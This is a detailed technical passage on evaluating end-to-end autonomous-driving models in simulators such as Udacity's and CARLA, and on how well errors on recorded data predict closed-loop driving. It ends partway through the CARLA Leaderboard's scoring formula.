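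SelfOracle could predict some failures up to six seconds ahead, but the design of the test probably helped. The weather worsened and improved gradually over a minute, so unusual images appeared well before many of the failures, and SelfOracle may have been detecting bad weather more than approaching danger. The team advises caution about this result. They also scored the alarms afterwards, on images saved from the runs, so no alarm slowed or stopped a car. The 77% is therefore the share of failures SelfOracle predicted, and the test didn't measure whether its alarms could prevent crashes.

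### Later failure predictors

A driving model can handle an unfamiliar image safely and fail on a familiar bend. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it does not examine the driving network. The two are linked only by having been trained on the same images. ThirdEye, a later predictor also developed and tested in Udacity's simulator, uses maps of the image areas that most influence the driving network's output, so it needs access to the network's internals, which an outside tester may not have. The 2024 paper compares both tools with methods that estimate the driving network's uncertainty about its own output.

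SelfOracle was still used as a baseline in 2025. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) introduces Foresee, a tool that estimates the risk of failure in simulated drives so that testers can focus on the most dangerous moments. Foresee found more near-misses than SelfOracle or random selection. It also helped DriveFuzz, a program that generates difficult driving scenarios in CARLA, expose more failures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the differences between simulated and physical tests, also cites SelfOracle and later work on failure prediction.

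Udacity has archived the simulator's code and marked the main version as deprecated, but Ecosyste.ms lists updated versions for Unity's 2019 and 2020 releases. The simulator remains an easy way to test a steering network or a failure predictor on an empty road. Scenarios with other vehicles and pedestrians require a larger simulator such as CARLA.

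## CARLA and its first tests, 2017 to 2019

CARLA gave researchers a closed-loop test with the junctions, traffic and pedestrians that Udacity's empty tracks lack. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona introduced it in 2017 because they found existing programs too limited. They wrote that open-source racing simulators had no cross traffic or traffic rules, while commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V had convincing cities but gave researchers little control over the scene and no detailed record of the rules a car broke. They built CARLA on Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine, and hired artists to create buildings, vehicles and people that anyone could reuse for free.

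### The simulated town

The first version of CARLA had two towns, Town 1 with 2.9 km of road and Town 2 with 1.4 km. Other cars kept to their lanes, obeyed traffic lights and speed limits, and chose their own routes at junctions. Pedestrians preferred sidewalks and marked crossings but could cross anywhere. If a car hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian disappeared and another soon appeared elsewhere. The simulator combined nine weather conditions with two sun positions, for 18 settings in all.

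Users choose the number of cameras on the car, their positions and their field of view. Besides ordinary colour images, the first version offered two "pseudo-sensors" with perfect output. One gave the distance to every point in the image, and the other labelled every pixel with one of 12 classes, such as road, pole or pedestrian. Later versions added radar and other sensors.

### One time step

CARLA runs as two programs, a server and a client. The server computes the simulated world's physics and renders the images. The client, written in Python, connects the driving model to the server. Before a trial, the client sends the server the weather setting, the number of cars and pedestrians to add, and the random seed that determines where they appear.

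At each step, the server sends the client the camera images and exact measurements. These include the car's position and speed, the force of any collision, the share of the car's outline that lies over the opposite lane or the sidewalk, the state of every traffic light, and the position of every other road user. The client passes the model only its intended inputs. In the 2017 tests, the cloned model received the front camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction. The model returns a steering value between −1 and 1, and throttle and brake values between 0 and 1. The client sends these commands to the server, which advances the simulation to the next step.

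The scoring code uses the measurements the model doesn't receive. It compares the car's position with the destination and logs collisions and lane departures. CARLA also has a synchronous mode, in which the server waits for the next command before advancing the simulation. This prevents a slow model from steering based on outdated images, which can happen in Udacity's simulator.

### Telling the model where to turn

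Junctions are difficult for behaviour cloning because the correct steering depends on where the driver is going. A network that minimises squared error will tend toward the average of the left and right turns in its training data, which may be straight ahead. Pomerleau had already seen a network's steering swing back and forth at a fork in the road.

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, solved this by giving the network the driver's intention as an extra input. While recording, the driver pressed a button before each junction to indicate left, right or straight on. A fourth command, to follow the road, applied the rest of the time. During tests, a route planner supplied the commands. Training looks for the network F that minimises

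Σ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the camera image and speed at moment i, cᵢ is the command, and aᵢ is the driver's action. The error ℓ is the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration.

The team tried two designs. In the simpler one, the network receives the command along with the image and can learn to ignore the command. In the branched design, all commands share the layers that process the image, but each command has its own branch of output layers, which is used only when that command is given. Each branch therefore learns only one kind of maneuver, such as left turns.

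The networks learned from two hours of human driving in Town 1. The team then tested them on 50 trips of at least 1 km in each town.

| Network | Trips completed, Town 1 | Trips completed, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% |
| Direction to the destination instead of a command | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| Branched | 88% | 64% |
| Branched, without recovery examples | 56% | 22% |
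| Branched, without altered images | 80% | 0% |

Giving the network the direction of the destination barely helped, because the car eventually left the road to take a shortcut. The recovery examples came from only 12 minutes of the recordings, in which software pushed the steering off course and the driver corrected it. The network trained on the corrections but not on the disturbances. The altered images had random changes in brightness, blur and noise. A network trained without them still completed most trips in Town 1 but could not complete any in Town 2.

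Ranking these networks by how often they committed infractions would have put them in the wrong order. In Town 1, the network without commands drove 5.76 km between infractions, while the branched network drove 2.34 km. The network without commands had no destination to reach, so it could take the easiest way at every junction.

### The 2017 benchmark

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the branched design as the imitation-learning entry in CARLA's first benchmark, this time trained on about 14 hours of human driving. They compared it with the modular system described earlier and with a network trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from a reward. The reward rose with speed and progress toward the destination and fell with collisions and driving on the sidewalk or in the opposite lane.

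Each model faced four tasks: driving to a destination straight ahead, making one turn, navigating to any destination in an empty town, and navigating among cars and pedestrians. Trips in Town 1 averaged 200 metres for the first task and 770 metres for the last two, compared with 100 and 360 metres in Town 2. The team trained the models only in Town 1, in four kinds of weather, and tested them in both towns, in the same four kinds of weather and two new ones.

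A trip counted as a success if the car arrived within the time needed to drive the best route at 10 km/h. The modular system cruised at twice that speed, so the time limit was generous. Cars could ignore traffic lights and speed limits, and a collision did not end the trip. The team reports 25 trials for each combination of task, town and set of weather conditions. They probably ran 25 in each kind of weather, because 25 trials can only produce multiples of 4%, which rules out a result such as 83%.

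The table below gives the percentage of successful trips for the modular system, imitation learning and reinforcement learning, in that order.

| Task | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98 / 95 / 89 | 100 / 98 / 86 | 92 / 97 / 74 | 50 / 80 / 68 |
| One turn | 82 / 89 / 34 | 95 / 90 / 16 | 61 / 59 / 12 | 50 / 48 / 20 |
| Navigation | 80 / 86 / 14 | 94 / 84 / 2 | 24 / 40 / 3 | 47 / 44 / 6 |
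| Navigation with traffic | 77 / 83 / 7 | 89 / 82 / 2 | 24 / 38 / 2 | 44 / 42 / 4 |

New weather made almost no difference to imitation learning, but the new town cut its success rate in traffic from 83% to 38%, even though the trips there were half as long. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town, so Town 2's textures and buildings were new to the models. The new weather was also fairly close to the old. The modular system's performance fell just as much in the new town, despite its hand-written rules. Its perception network often failed to find the road there, which left the planner without usable input.

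Reinforcement learning did far worse despite about 12 days of simulated driving. The team suggests that it needed more tuning than was practical in such a slow simulator. But the agent drove the farthest between collisions with pedestrians in three of the four conditions, perhaps because the penalty for hitting one was large.

In the earlier test, the same imitation method had completed 64% of trips in Town 2, on longer routes and with one-seventh as much training data. The tests may also have differed in time limits and weather, so a success rate in Town 2 is hard to interpret without knowing the rest of the set-up.

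### Why a harder test followed

In the 2017 benchmark, a trip could count as a success even if the car crashed. When driving in traffic in the new town, the imitation model hit a static object every 0.40 km on average, a car every 0.59 km and a pedestrian every 1.88 km. Together, that is a collision about every 210 metres, on trips that averaged 360 metres. The failed trips may have had a disproportionate share of the collisions, but many of the successful ones probably included a collision too.

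Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that three of the four tasks took place in an empty town, so the benchmark mostly measured lane keeping and right-angled turns. Counting infractions was ambiguous, because a car that left the road and then hit a wall could have committed one infraction or two. By 2019 the test also left little room for improvement, since the team's model, the best of five training runs, completed 90% of the hardest task in the new town and weather.

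NoCrash, a replacement for the original CARLA benchmark, kept the two towns and six kinds of weather but changed the traffic and the definition of success. The model drives the same 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A trial fails if the car has a collision above a set force or runs out of time.

The training data came from an automated expert with privileged information. The expert drove at about 35 km/h on straight roads and 15 km/h in turns, slowed for pedestrians less than 15 metres away, and stopped for those within 5 metres. It never overtook or changed lanes, so a model trained to imitate it could not learn to do either. The team collected more than 400 hours of this driving and kept 100, but trained most models on only 10.

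Their model, CILRS, is a conditional imitation network with a larger image-processing part, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. It also predicts the car's speed from the image. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for CILRS, the same network without speed prediction, and the 2017 conditional imitation network.

| Traffic | 2017 network | Without speed prediction | CILRS |
|---|---|---|---|
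| Empty, training town and weather | 79 | 92 | 97 |
| Regular, training town and weather | 60 | 72 | 83 |
| Dense, training town and weather | 21 | 28 | 42 |
| Empty, new town and weather | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular, new town and weather | 13 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense, new town and weather | 2 | 13 | 24 |

Dense traffic lowered CILRS's score more than a new town and weather did. Without traffic, the score fell only seven points from the training conditions to a new town and weather, but in the training town it fell 55 points between empty and dense traffic. No other method in the comparison, including those with partly modular designs, did better in dense traffic. In the new town and weather, 37% of CILRS's dense-traffic trials ended in collisions with vehicles and another 14% in collisions with pedestrians. The model also reacted better to common types and colours of car than to rare ones.

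NoCrash also has a weakness, because running a red light does not end a trial. CILRS completed 97% of its trips in the empty training town while running 47% of the red lights it reached. In the new town and weather, it ran 64% of them and still completed 90% of its trips.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Some models trained by behavior cloning stopped the car and never moved again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. They counted it in a trial if, when time ran out, the car had been still with no throttle for at least eight seconds.

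The cause lies in the training data. A driving model needs its speed as an input to decide whether to accelerate or brake. But when the expert's car is stopped, it nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. At ten frames a second, a 30-second wait at a red light gives about 300 examples of zero speed with no throttle and only a few of zero speed with throttle. The network can therefore learn to treat low speed as a reason not to accelerate, when the real reason was the light. This mistake is known as causal confusion. The learned rule is almost always right on recorded data, but when the model drives and comes to a stop, the rule keeps it from applying the throttle, so the car stays stopped.

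More data of the same kind made the problem worse. In the empty new town with new weather, CILRS ran out of time in 4% of trials when trained on 10 hours of data and in 42% when trained on 100 hours. Its success rate fell from 91% to 55%. The two versions did equally well in the training town, so testing only there would not have revealed the decline.

The team addressed this by also training the network to estimate speed from the image. The network learned to use visual signs of speed, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, and relied less on the speed reading. This raised success in the empty new town from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck. Results also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

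Reinforcement learning, the weakest method in 2017, later came close to solving NoCrash. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports nearly perfect driving across the benchmark's traffic levels and towns. Its results were well ahead of those of CILRS and, in dense traffic, better than those of CARLA's hand-written autopilot. However, its best version used a compact description of the scene rather than the camera image alone.

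### Later versions of CARLA

NoCrash ran on CARLA 0.8.4, released in June 2018. A month later the developers released 0.9.0, which had a redesigned programming interface, and they restored functions from the 0.8 versions over the next several releases, according to the release list on CARLA's website. Version 0.9.6 added new pedestrians with their own navigation, and 0.9.7 added a new system for controlling traffic. *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that newer versions also have more accurate vehicle volumes and more realistic wheel friction, suspension and centres of mass.

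A NoCrash score from a 0.9 release of CARLA cannot be compared with one from 0.8. "Dense traffic" in the two versions involves different cars and pedestrians that move by different rules, the model's car responds differently to the same command, and the camera images have changed. A higher score could come from a better model or an easier simulation. Even the 2017 results and the first NoCrash results come from slightly different simulations, since CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018) introduced new pedestrian models.

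Repeated runs also became more consistent. Codevilla and colleagues had to run each NoCrash test three times because version 0.8.4 gave different results for the same model. Version 0.9.11 made the traffic repeatable, and CVC's *New version of CARLA released* (2021) lists fully repeatable physics among the improvements in 0.9.12.

CARLA's maps also grew. Town 12, which MattRowe18 (2022) announced in *CARLA 0.9.14 Release*, measures 10 by 10 km and ranges from high-rise streets to cornfields. In December 2024, version 0.10.0 moved CARLA from Unreal Engine 4.26 to 5.5, which brought more realistic lighting and a different physics engine. The developers also rebuilt Town 10 with new buildings, potholes and speed bumps, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. They had to modify example scenarios to fit the new layout, according to CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024), so a test in Town 10 depends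 on the version of CARLA used.

The older engine remained in use alongside the new one. Version 0.9.16, the latest on CARLA's release list, came out in September 2025, nine months after 0.10.0. CARLA (2025) describes its support for driving on the left and for exporting scenes to other simulators. In November 2026, TIER IV (2026), a Japanese company, announced that it had contributed to CARLA 1.0's built-in support for Autoware, the company's open-source driving software. Some researchers are slow to adopt new versions. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, still uses version 0.9.15 and six of the older towns.

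*Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes driving agents trained entirely on CARLA's maps, but in a separate simulator, using reinforcement learning. On eight graphics processors, that simulator runs 10.5 million driving steps per second, slightly more than the 2017 reinforcement-learning model used in its entire training.

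## Whether error on recorded data predicts driving, studied from 2018 to 2026

The same average steering error can be harmless or can take a car out of its lane, depending on its pattern over time. Suppose a model is always off by 0.05 radians at the steering wheel, about the RMSE of the model that won Udacity's challenge. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front tyres, the tyres are off by 0.0033 radians, or 0.2 degrees. For a car with wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) and a tyre error of δ radians, the sideways drift after a distance s is about

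y ≈ δs² / 2L

Two models with the same RMSE of exactly 0.05 can take a car off its line by very different amounts. If the first model's steering error is always 0.05 in the same direction, a car with a wheelbase of 2.85 metres is 0.94 metres off its line after 40 metres, which takes less than three seconds at 54 km/h. If the second model's error is the same size but changes direction with every frame, at 20 frames a second, the swings to the left and right cancel, and the car is less than two centimetres off its line after the same distance.

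This calculation assumes the drift goes uncorrected. In practice, the camera view changes as the car moves sideways, and a good model would steer back well before the car had drifted a metre. Tests on recorded data cannot show whether a model makes this correction. Since 2018, several teams have tested the same models both on recorded data and while driving, to find out how often models with low error also drive well.

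### Forty-five models in CARLA

In their 2018 study, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 versions of a conditional imitation network in CARLA's Town 1. They varied the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), the cameras, the depth of the network and the training method. The networks controlled only the steering, and the expert program supplied the throttle and brake. The team saved each network at 11 points in its training, measured its steering error on recorded drives, and ran it on 25 trips in traffic.

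The table shows how strongly each measure of error correlated with the share of trips completed in Town 2, in weather that was new to the networks. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. For each measure, the figures cover only the half of the networks that scored better on it.

| Measure on recorded data | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| MSE, front camera | 0.39 |
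| MSE, front camera, with disturbed driving | 0.54 |
| MSE, three cameras | 0.77 |
| MAE, front camera | 0.61 |
| Thresholded relative error, front camera | 0.64 |
| Quantised classification error, front camera | 0.65 |

MSE on front-camera images was the usual test at the time, but it had the weakest correlation with success. The correlation was 0.39 in magnitude, so MSE accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success. In Town 2, two of the networks had the same MSE of 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. Two models with similar errors in Town 1 also drove very differently. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such mistakes last only a few frames, so they barely change the average error.

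Including the side cameras made error on recorded data a better predictor of driving because they faced 30 degrees to the left and right, and so showed roughly what a car would see after turning off course. A network with a low error on these images has learned to steer back. The disturbed drives improved the prediction for the same reason.

The last two measures in the table need no extra cameras. Quantised classification error sorts each steering value into left, straight or right and counts how often the network's class differs from the expert's. Thresholded relative error counts the frames in which

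|âᵢ − aᵢ| ≥ α|aᵢ|

where aᵢ is the expert's steering, âᵢ is the network's, and α was 0.1 in the team's detailed comparison. An error of one degree therefore counts on a straight road but not in a bend where the expert steers by 15 degrees. A huge error counts no more than a small one, so a few frames cannot dominate the result. The test is strict, and every network in the comparison failed it in at least 89% of frames. In effect, it ranked them by how often they matched the expert almost exactly.

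Codevilla and colleagues then used each measure to choose the best setting for each of six training features, such as the amount of data, in each of the two towns. Thresholded relative error led to the best-driving model in 10 of the 12 cases. MSE did so in 6, only slightly more than the four or five expected from choosing at random.

The team also multiplied each error by the car's speed and summed the products over successive frames, which should separate a steady bias from errors that cancel out. Contrary to what the drift example suggests, this measure predicted success no better than plain MAE. A possible reason is that a network with a steady bias on recorded images may still correct itself once the view changes. If so, its errors on the expert's path matter less than its errors away from that path, as the side-camera result also suggests.

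No single measure could have perfectly predicted all of the team's measures of driving, because those were imperfectly correlated with one another too. The correlation between how far a network got toward its destination and how far it drove between infractions was only 0.44.

### Udacity's challenge models in PreScan

Codevilla and colleagues compared models with one another, while Ul Haq and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a model that passes a test on images will also keep its lane. They ran Autumn and Chauffeur, two models from Udacity's challenge, in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator.

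They first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. Of 100 simulated drives, 92 had steering similar to some stretch of Udacity's test recording. Autumn's average error differed by 0.7 degrees between the simulated and real versions, and Chauffeur's by 2 degrees. Whenever Chauffeur's two results differed by more than 2.5 degrees, it did worse on the simulated images. The team suggests that Chauffeur had overfitted to the texture of real images. Some of its later failures may therefore have come from the simulator's graphics.

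The main experiment used 50 random scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. A model passed the image test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and it passed the driving test if it stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. Autumn passed the image test but failed the driving test in 44% of scenarios, and Chauffeur did so in 34%. Neither model passed the driving test in a scenario where it had failed the image test.

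Ul Haq and colleagues extended the study in 2021 with 90 scenarios and a third model, Komanda, the winner of the challenge. Disagreement rose to 45.5% for Autumn and 63.3% for Chauffeur, and was 60% for Komanda.

| Model | Passed both tests | Passed on images only | Passed driving only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

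Across the three models, only 23% of the passes on images were followed by a pass in driving. The overall pass rate in driving was 17%, so passing the image test barely improved a model's chances. Failing it was much more informative, because 74 of the 76 failures on images were followed by a failure in driving. The road was short in the two exceptions, and the team concluded that the car would have strayed further on a longer road.

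These percentages depend on the pass marks. The team looked for the steering error that would move a car one metre sideways at 30 km/h in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time, and arrived at about 2.5 degrees. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But a car with its front tyres turned by 2.5 degrees follows a curve, and with the wheelbase used above it would end up nearly four metres to the side. If the steering wheel is turned by 2.5 degrees instead, the car would drift only about a quarter of a metre. The two pass marks are therefore probably not equally strict.

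The unit of the steering values adds to the doubt. The team assumed that the labels were in units of 25 degrees. If they are in radians at the steering wheel, the simulated car may have responded to the models' commands differently from the car that recorded the training data, and the conversion would then have caused some of the failures.

The general finding is more reliable than the exact percentages. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the steering threshold would change the counts but not the conclusion. They also calculated rank correlations, which need no thresholds, between steering error and distance from the lane centre. These were below 0.5 for all three models.

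The image test could still save time if testers knew when to trust it, since each simulated drive took up to half an hour. The team ran more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, and used a program to search for rules linking features of a scenario, such as rain or a curved road, to agreement between the tests. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed from model to model, so a rule for one would not have helped with another.

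### The moments before a failure

The average error over a whole drive can hide a brief but serious mistake. If a model's steering is off by 1 degree for 57 seconds and by 15 degrees for the last 3, its mean error is only 1.7 degrees. It passes the test on recorded images, even though the car would have left the road.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella make this and two other criticisms of Ul Haq and colleagues' first study in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023). One is that the "correct" steering came from PreScan's autopilot, which drove the scenario separately along its own path, so its images could be quite different from those the model saw as it went off the road. The other is that the study matched real and simulated drives by steering angle, although the images sometimes looked very different.

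Stocco and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment with one model driving in a simulator and another driving a small radio-controlled car. They used a neural network to make the simulated images look more realistic. They scored only the images just before each failure, taking the correct steering for each from the most similar-looking image in the training data. With these changes, tests on recorded images and driving tests largely agreed. High steering error predicted failures with few false alarms and few misses, and errors built up in most of the image sequences that led to a failure.

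The result from Stocco and colleagues weakens the claim that dangerous errors are invisible in single images, but driving tests are still needed because a tester must let the model drive until it fails to find the images just before a failure. They scored models on views from the models' own mistaken paths, and such views are rare in an ordinary recording of a competent driver. Their finding therefore fits with the benefit of side cameras in CARLA.

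Their point about reliable labels also applies to a small study in Udacity's simulator. In *LaksNet*, Polamreddy and Zhang (2023) trained 11 networks and measured each one's MSE on 30 images and how long it stayed on the track at about 10 miles an hour.

| Network | MSE on 30 images | Seconds on the track |
|---|---|---|
| LaksNet | 0.091 | 150 |
| NVIDIA's design | 0.014 | 120 |
| GoogleNet | 0.023 | 50 |
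| ResNet101 | 0.020 | 14 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.023 | 7 |

LaksNet, Polamreddy and Zhang's own small network, drove the longest despite having the second-highest error of the 11 networks. GoogleNet and DenseNet201 had the same error, but one drove seven times as long as the other. Polamreddy and Zhang suggest that LaksNet did better on the track because it had not overfitted. An overfitted network fits its training examples so closely that it handles new ones badly.

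The recorded steering may be a better explanation. It was exactly zero on at least a dozen of the images, while LaksNet steered left by roughly 6 to 10 degrees. On a straight road, that would take the car off the track in a few seconds. But if the driver used a keyboard, the recording would contain zeros between taps even in a bend, and steering left might have been correct. The evidence is thin in any case, because there are only thirty images, the team gives only one time for each network, and every network left the track in under three minutes.

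### The car's own motion as a shortcut

Researchers often use nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real roads, to test models that plan a path. They measure how far the planned path lies from the one the human driver took. This measure has the same basic weakness as steering error, and models can also score well on it by using a shortcut.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) shows that a model can match the best results on nuScenes using only the car's own motion, such as its speed, with no view of the road. This is possible because a car's recent motion strongly predicts its path over the next few seconds. A car travelling at 10 metres a second on a straight road will usually be about 30 metres further on after three seconds. A model given only the speed can predict this as well as one that detects every lane marking and pedestrian. Similarly,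 in Udacity's challenge a program could have achieved a very low error by repeating the driver's last steering angle.

The shortcut works because the recordings are unbalanced. In most of them, the driver carries on unchanged for long stretches and rarely has to react. An average over all frames is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles the difficult ones. Codevilla and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored three existing models on dashboard videos of real city driving. The models chose the right action 78% to 83% of the time over all frames, but in turns the weakest was right 32% of the time and the best 51%.

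A low path error on nuScenes therefore does not show whether a model uses its cameras well. On an easy road, a good driver's plan would lie close to the recorded path, but so can the plan of a model that uses its cameras poorly.

### NAVSIM and the driving scores of 2026

NAVSIM, a test from 2024, addresses the shortcut without letting the model drive. The model receives sensor data from a moment in a real recording and plans the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along this plan while every other road user repeats its recorded movements. Instead of comparing the plan with the human driver's path, NAVSIM checks it against rules:

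Score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. Violating either condition can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A plan that is perfect except for a progress value of 0.8 scores 11/12, or about 0.92. If the same plan hits a parked car, it scores 0. Leaving more room than the human driver did when overtaking a cyclist does not lower the score, although it would increase the path error.

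Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this score predicts driving in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* They collected published results for models that other researchers had also tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, and compared how the two tests ranked the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

Path error predicted driving score poorly in a comparison of seven models. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher score, but the numbers in their own table give about −0.14. With so few models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. UniAD had the lowest path error and the second-lowest driving score.

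NAVSIM's score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 for eight models.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

Eight models are too few to establish how well error on recorded data predicts driving. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.90 from a sample this small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Much of the agreement also comes from the three weakest models, which rank in the same order on both tests. Among the top five, which a reader would most want to tell apart, the correlation falls to 0.6.

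The numbers also come from different papers. Wang and colleagues excluded models when the two tests clearly used different versions of the model, but acknowledge that some differences may remain. The eight models vary in their image-processing networks, sensors and training data. Newer models tend to do better on most tests, which alone would produce some correlation. Most of the driving scores probably come from single runs, and the same model can differ by about 5 points between runs. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are only 2.3 points apart, so another run could reverse their order.

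The figures of −0.36 and 0.90 are not directly comparable, because they come from different groups of models, with only three in common, and from different versions of Bench2Drive's scoring rules.

SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It scores best of the eight models on collisions, staying on the road and time gaps, but comes only fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which they say incurs penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the driving scores in this comparison follow a version of the rules that doesn't count slow driving. SafeDrive also has a higher progress value than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both drove better. A more likely explanation is something that NAVSIM does not test, such as how the model performs when other cars react to it or when its own small errors add up.

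Of the parts of NAVSIM's score, progress had the highest correlation with driving score, at 0.83, while avoiding collisions had only 0.45. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so that part could hardly separate them, and its low correlation does not show that collisions matter less. The models also differed little on time gaps and comfort, so Wang and colleagues could drop both from the formula and still get a correlation of 0.90.

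Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found weaker correlations in a larger CARLA study, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 82 variants of TransFuser, a model that combines camera images and lidar, on Longest6, a set of 36 routes of about 1.5 km each with dense traffic. Codevilla and colleagues' quantised classification error had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score, and their thresholded relative error had one of 0.56. Both had correlations of about 0.65 with success rate in the 2018 study, which used simpler towns and networks that controlled only the steering. NAVSIM's score also predicted driving less well than the team's own measure.

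That measure gives more weight to errors in situations the network has not learned well. Aich and colleagues ran each network several times on the same input while randomly switching off some of its units, a technique called dropout. If the outputs varied widely, they treated the network as uncertain. In simplified form, the measure is

(1/n) Σ uᵢ^γ × errorᵢ

where uᵢ is the variance of the outputs for frame i and γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. The full version combines several kinds of error. It had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. When the team estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80.

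The experiment may have favoured this measure. The team created many of the 82 variants by leaving dropout on while the model drove, which probably makes both its driving worse and its outputs more variable. They also tuned how much each kind of error counted, and if they did so on the same 82 variants, 0.69 is too high an estimate for new models. In tests with small physical vehicles, uncertainty weighting gave the best predictions in short indoor scenarios. On longer outdoor routes, it predicted the success rate best but came second to plain steering and throttle error in predicting the driving score.

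### The case for recorded data

Testing models on recorded data endangers no one, and it remains popular partly because driving tests are slow. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, needed three days on one graphics card to test a single model on Longest6, while scoring its detections took about four minutes. At that rate, a team could score about a thousand versions in the time it takes to test one on Longest6.

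Repeatability matters as much as speed. If a driving score can change by 5 points between runs, a team may not notice a 2-point improvement in its model. A fixed model gets the same score every time on a fixed set of recordings, which makes small improvements visible.

Recordings also contain real streets, light and people. A driving test in a simulator only approximates driving on the road, because its images are artificial and its traffic follows programmed rules. Chauffeur's larger errors in PreScan show that a model may do badly in a simulator partly because of how the simulator looks. It isn't obvious in advance whether leaving out real images or leaving out driving makes a test worse for a given model.

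In some settings, scores on recorded data predict driving well. Schreier and colleagues fitted 16 object detectors into the same modular driving system and found that detection scores had correlations of up to 0.85 with the driving score and up to 0.955 with the number of collisions. Object detection is easier to score than steering because a pedestrian's position can be checked, whereas there is often no single correct way to steer. However, the team calculated the detection scores from data logged while each system was driving, so, as in Stocco and colleagues' experiment, each detector was scored on situations that its own system's driving had led to. Scores from a separate recording might predict driving less well.

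The PreScan results support a more modest use of error on recorded data, which is to reject bad models early. Models with a large average error almost always failed at driving, so a team can discard them and save its simulator time for the rest.

Recorded error also predicts driving more reliably among versions of one design than among unrelated designs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Waymo, a robotaxi company, which found that error on recorded data and failures in driving followed a regular mathematical relationship as the company increased data and computing power within one family of models. The relationship did not hold across different designs. Recorded error is therefore a safer guide for a team checking whether more data has improved its own model than for a reader comparing designs from different papers.

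## The CARLA Leaderboard from 2020 and its driving score

The driving score that Wang and colleagues compared with NAVSIM's comes from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public test that opened in 2020. CARLA's *release 0.9.10* (2020) linked to its website that September. Teams submit their driving software to the Leaderboard and the organisers run it on secret routes, whereas teams ran the earlier NoCrash benchmark themselves, in two towns that anyone could study.

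### Hidden routes and two tracks

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes how version 1 worked. A team submitted its model in a Docker container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. The server ran the model on ten routes across two secret towns, with each route driven in two kinds of weather. It repeated these 20 drives five times with different random seeds, and the final score was the average over all 100 drives.

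The model receives its route as a list of coordinates, called target points, each with an instruction such as "turn left" or "change lane". CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets out two tracks. On the SENSORS track, models may use cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer. On the MAP track, they may also use a detailed map of the town. Version 1 of the leaderboard allowed up to four cameras, one lidar and two radars, and version 2 doubled these limits. CARLA bans teams that use privileged information.

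A drive ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route or does nothing for three minutes of simulated time. The score up to that point still counts.

### The formula

The driving score for route i is

Dᵢ = Rᵢ × Pᵢ, where Pᵢ = Π pⱼ^nⱼ

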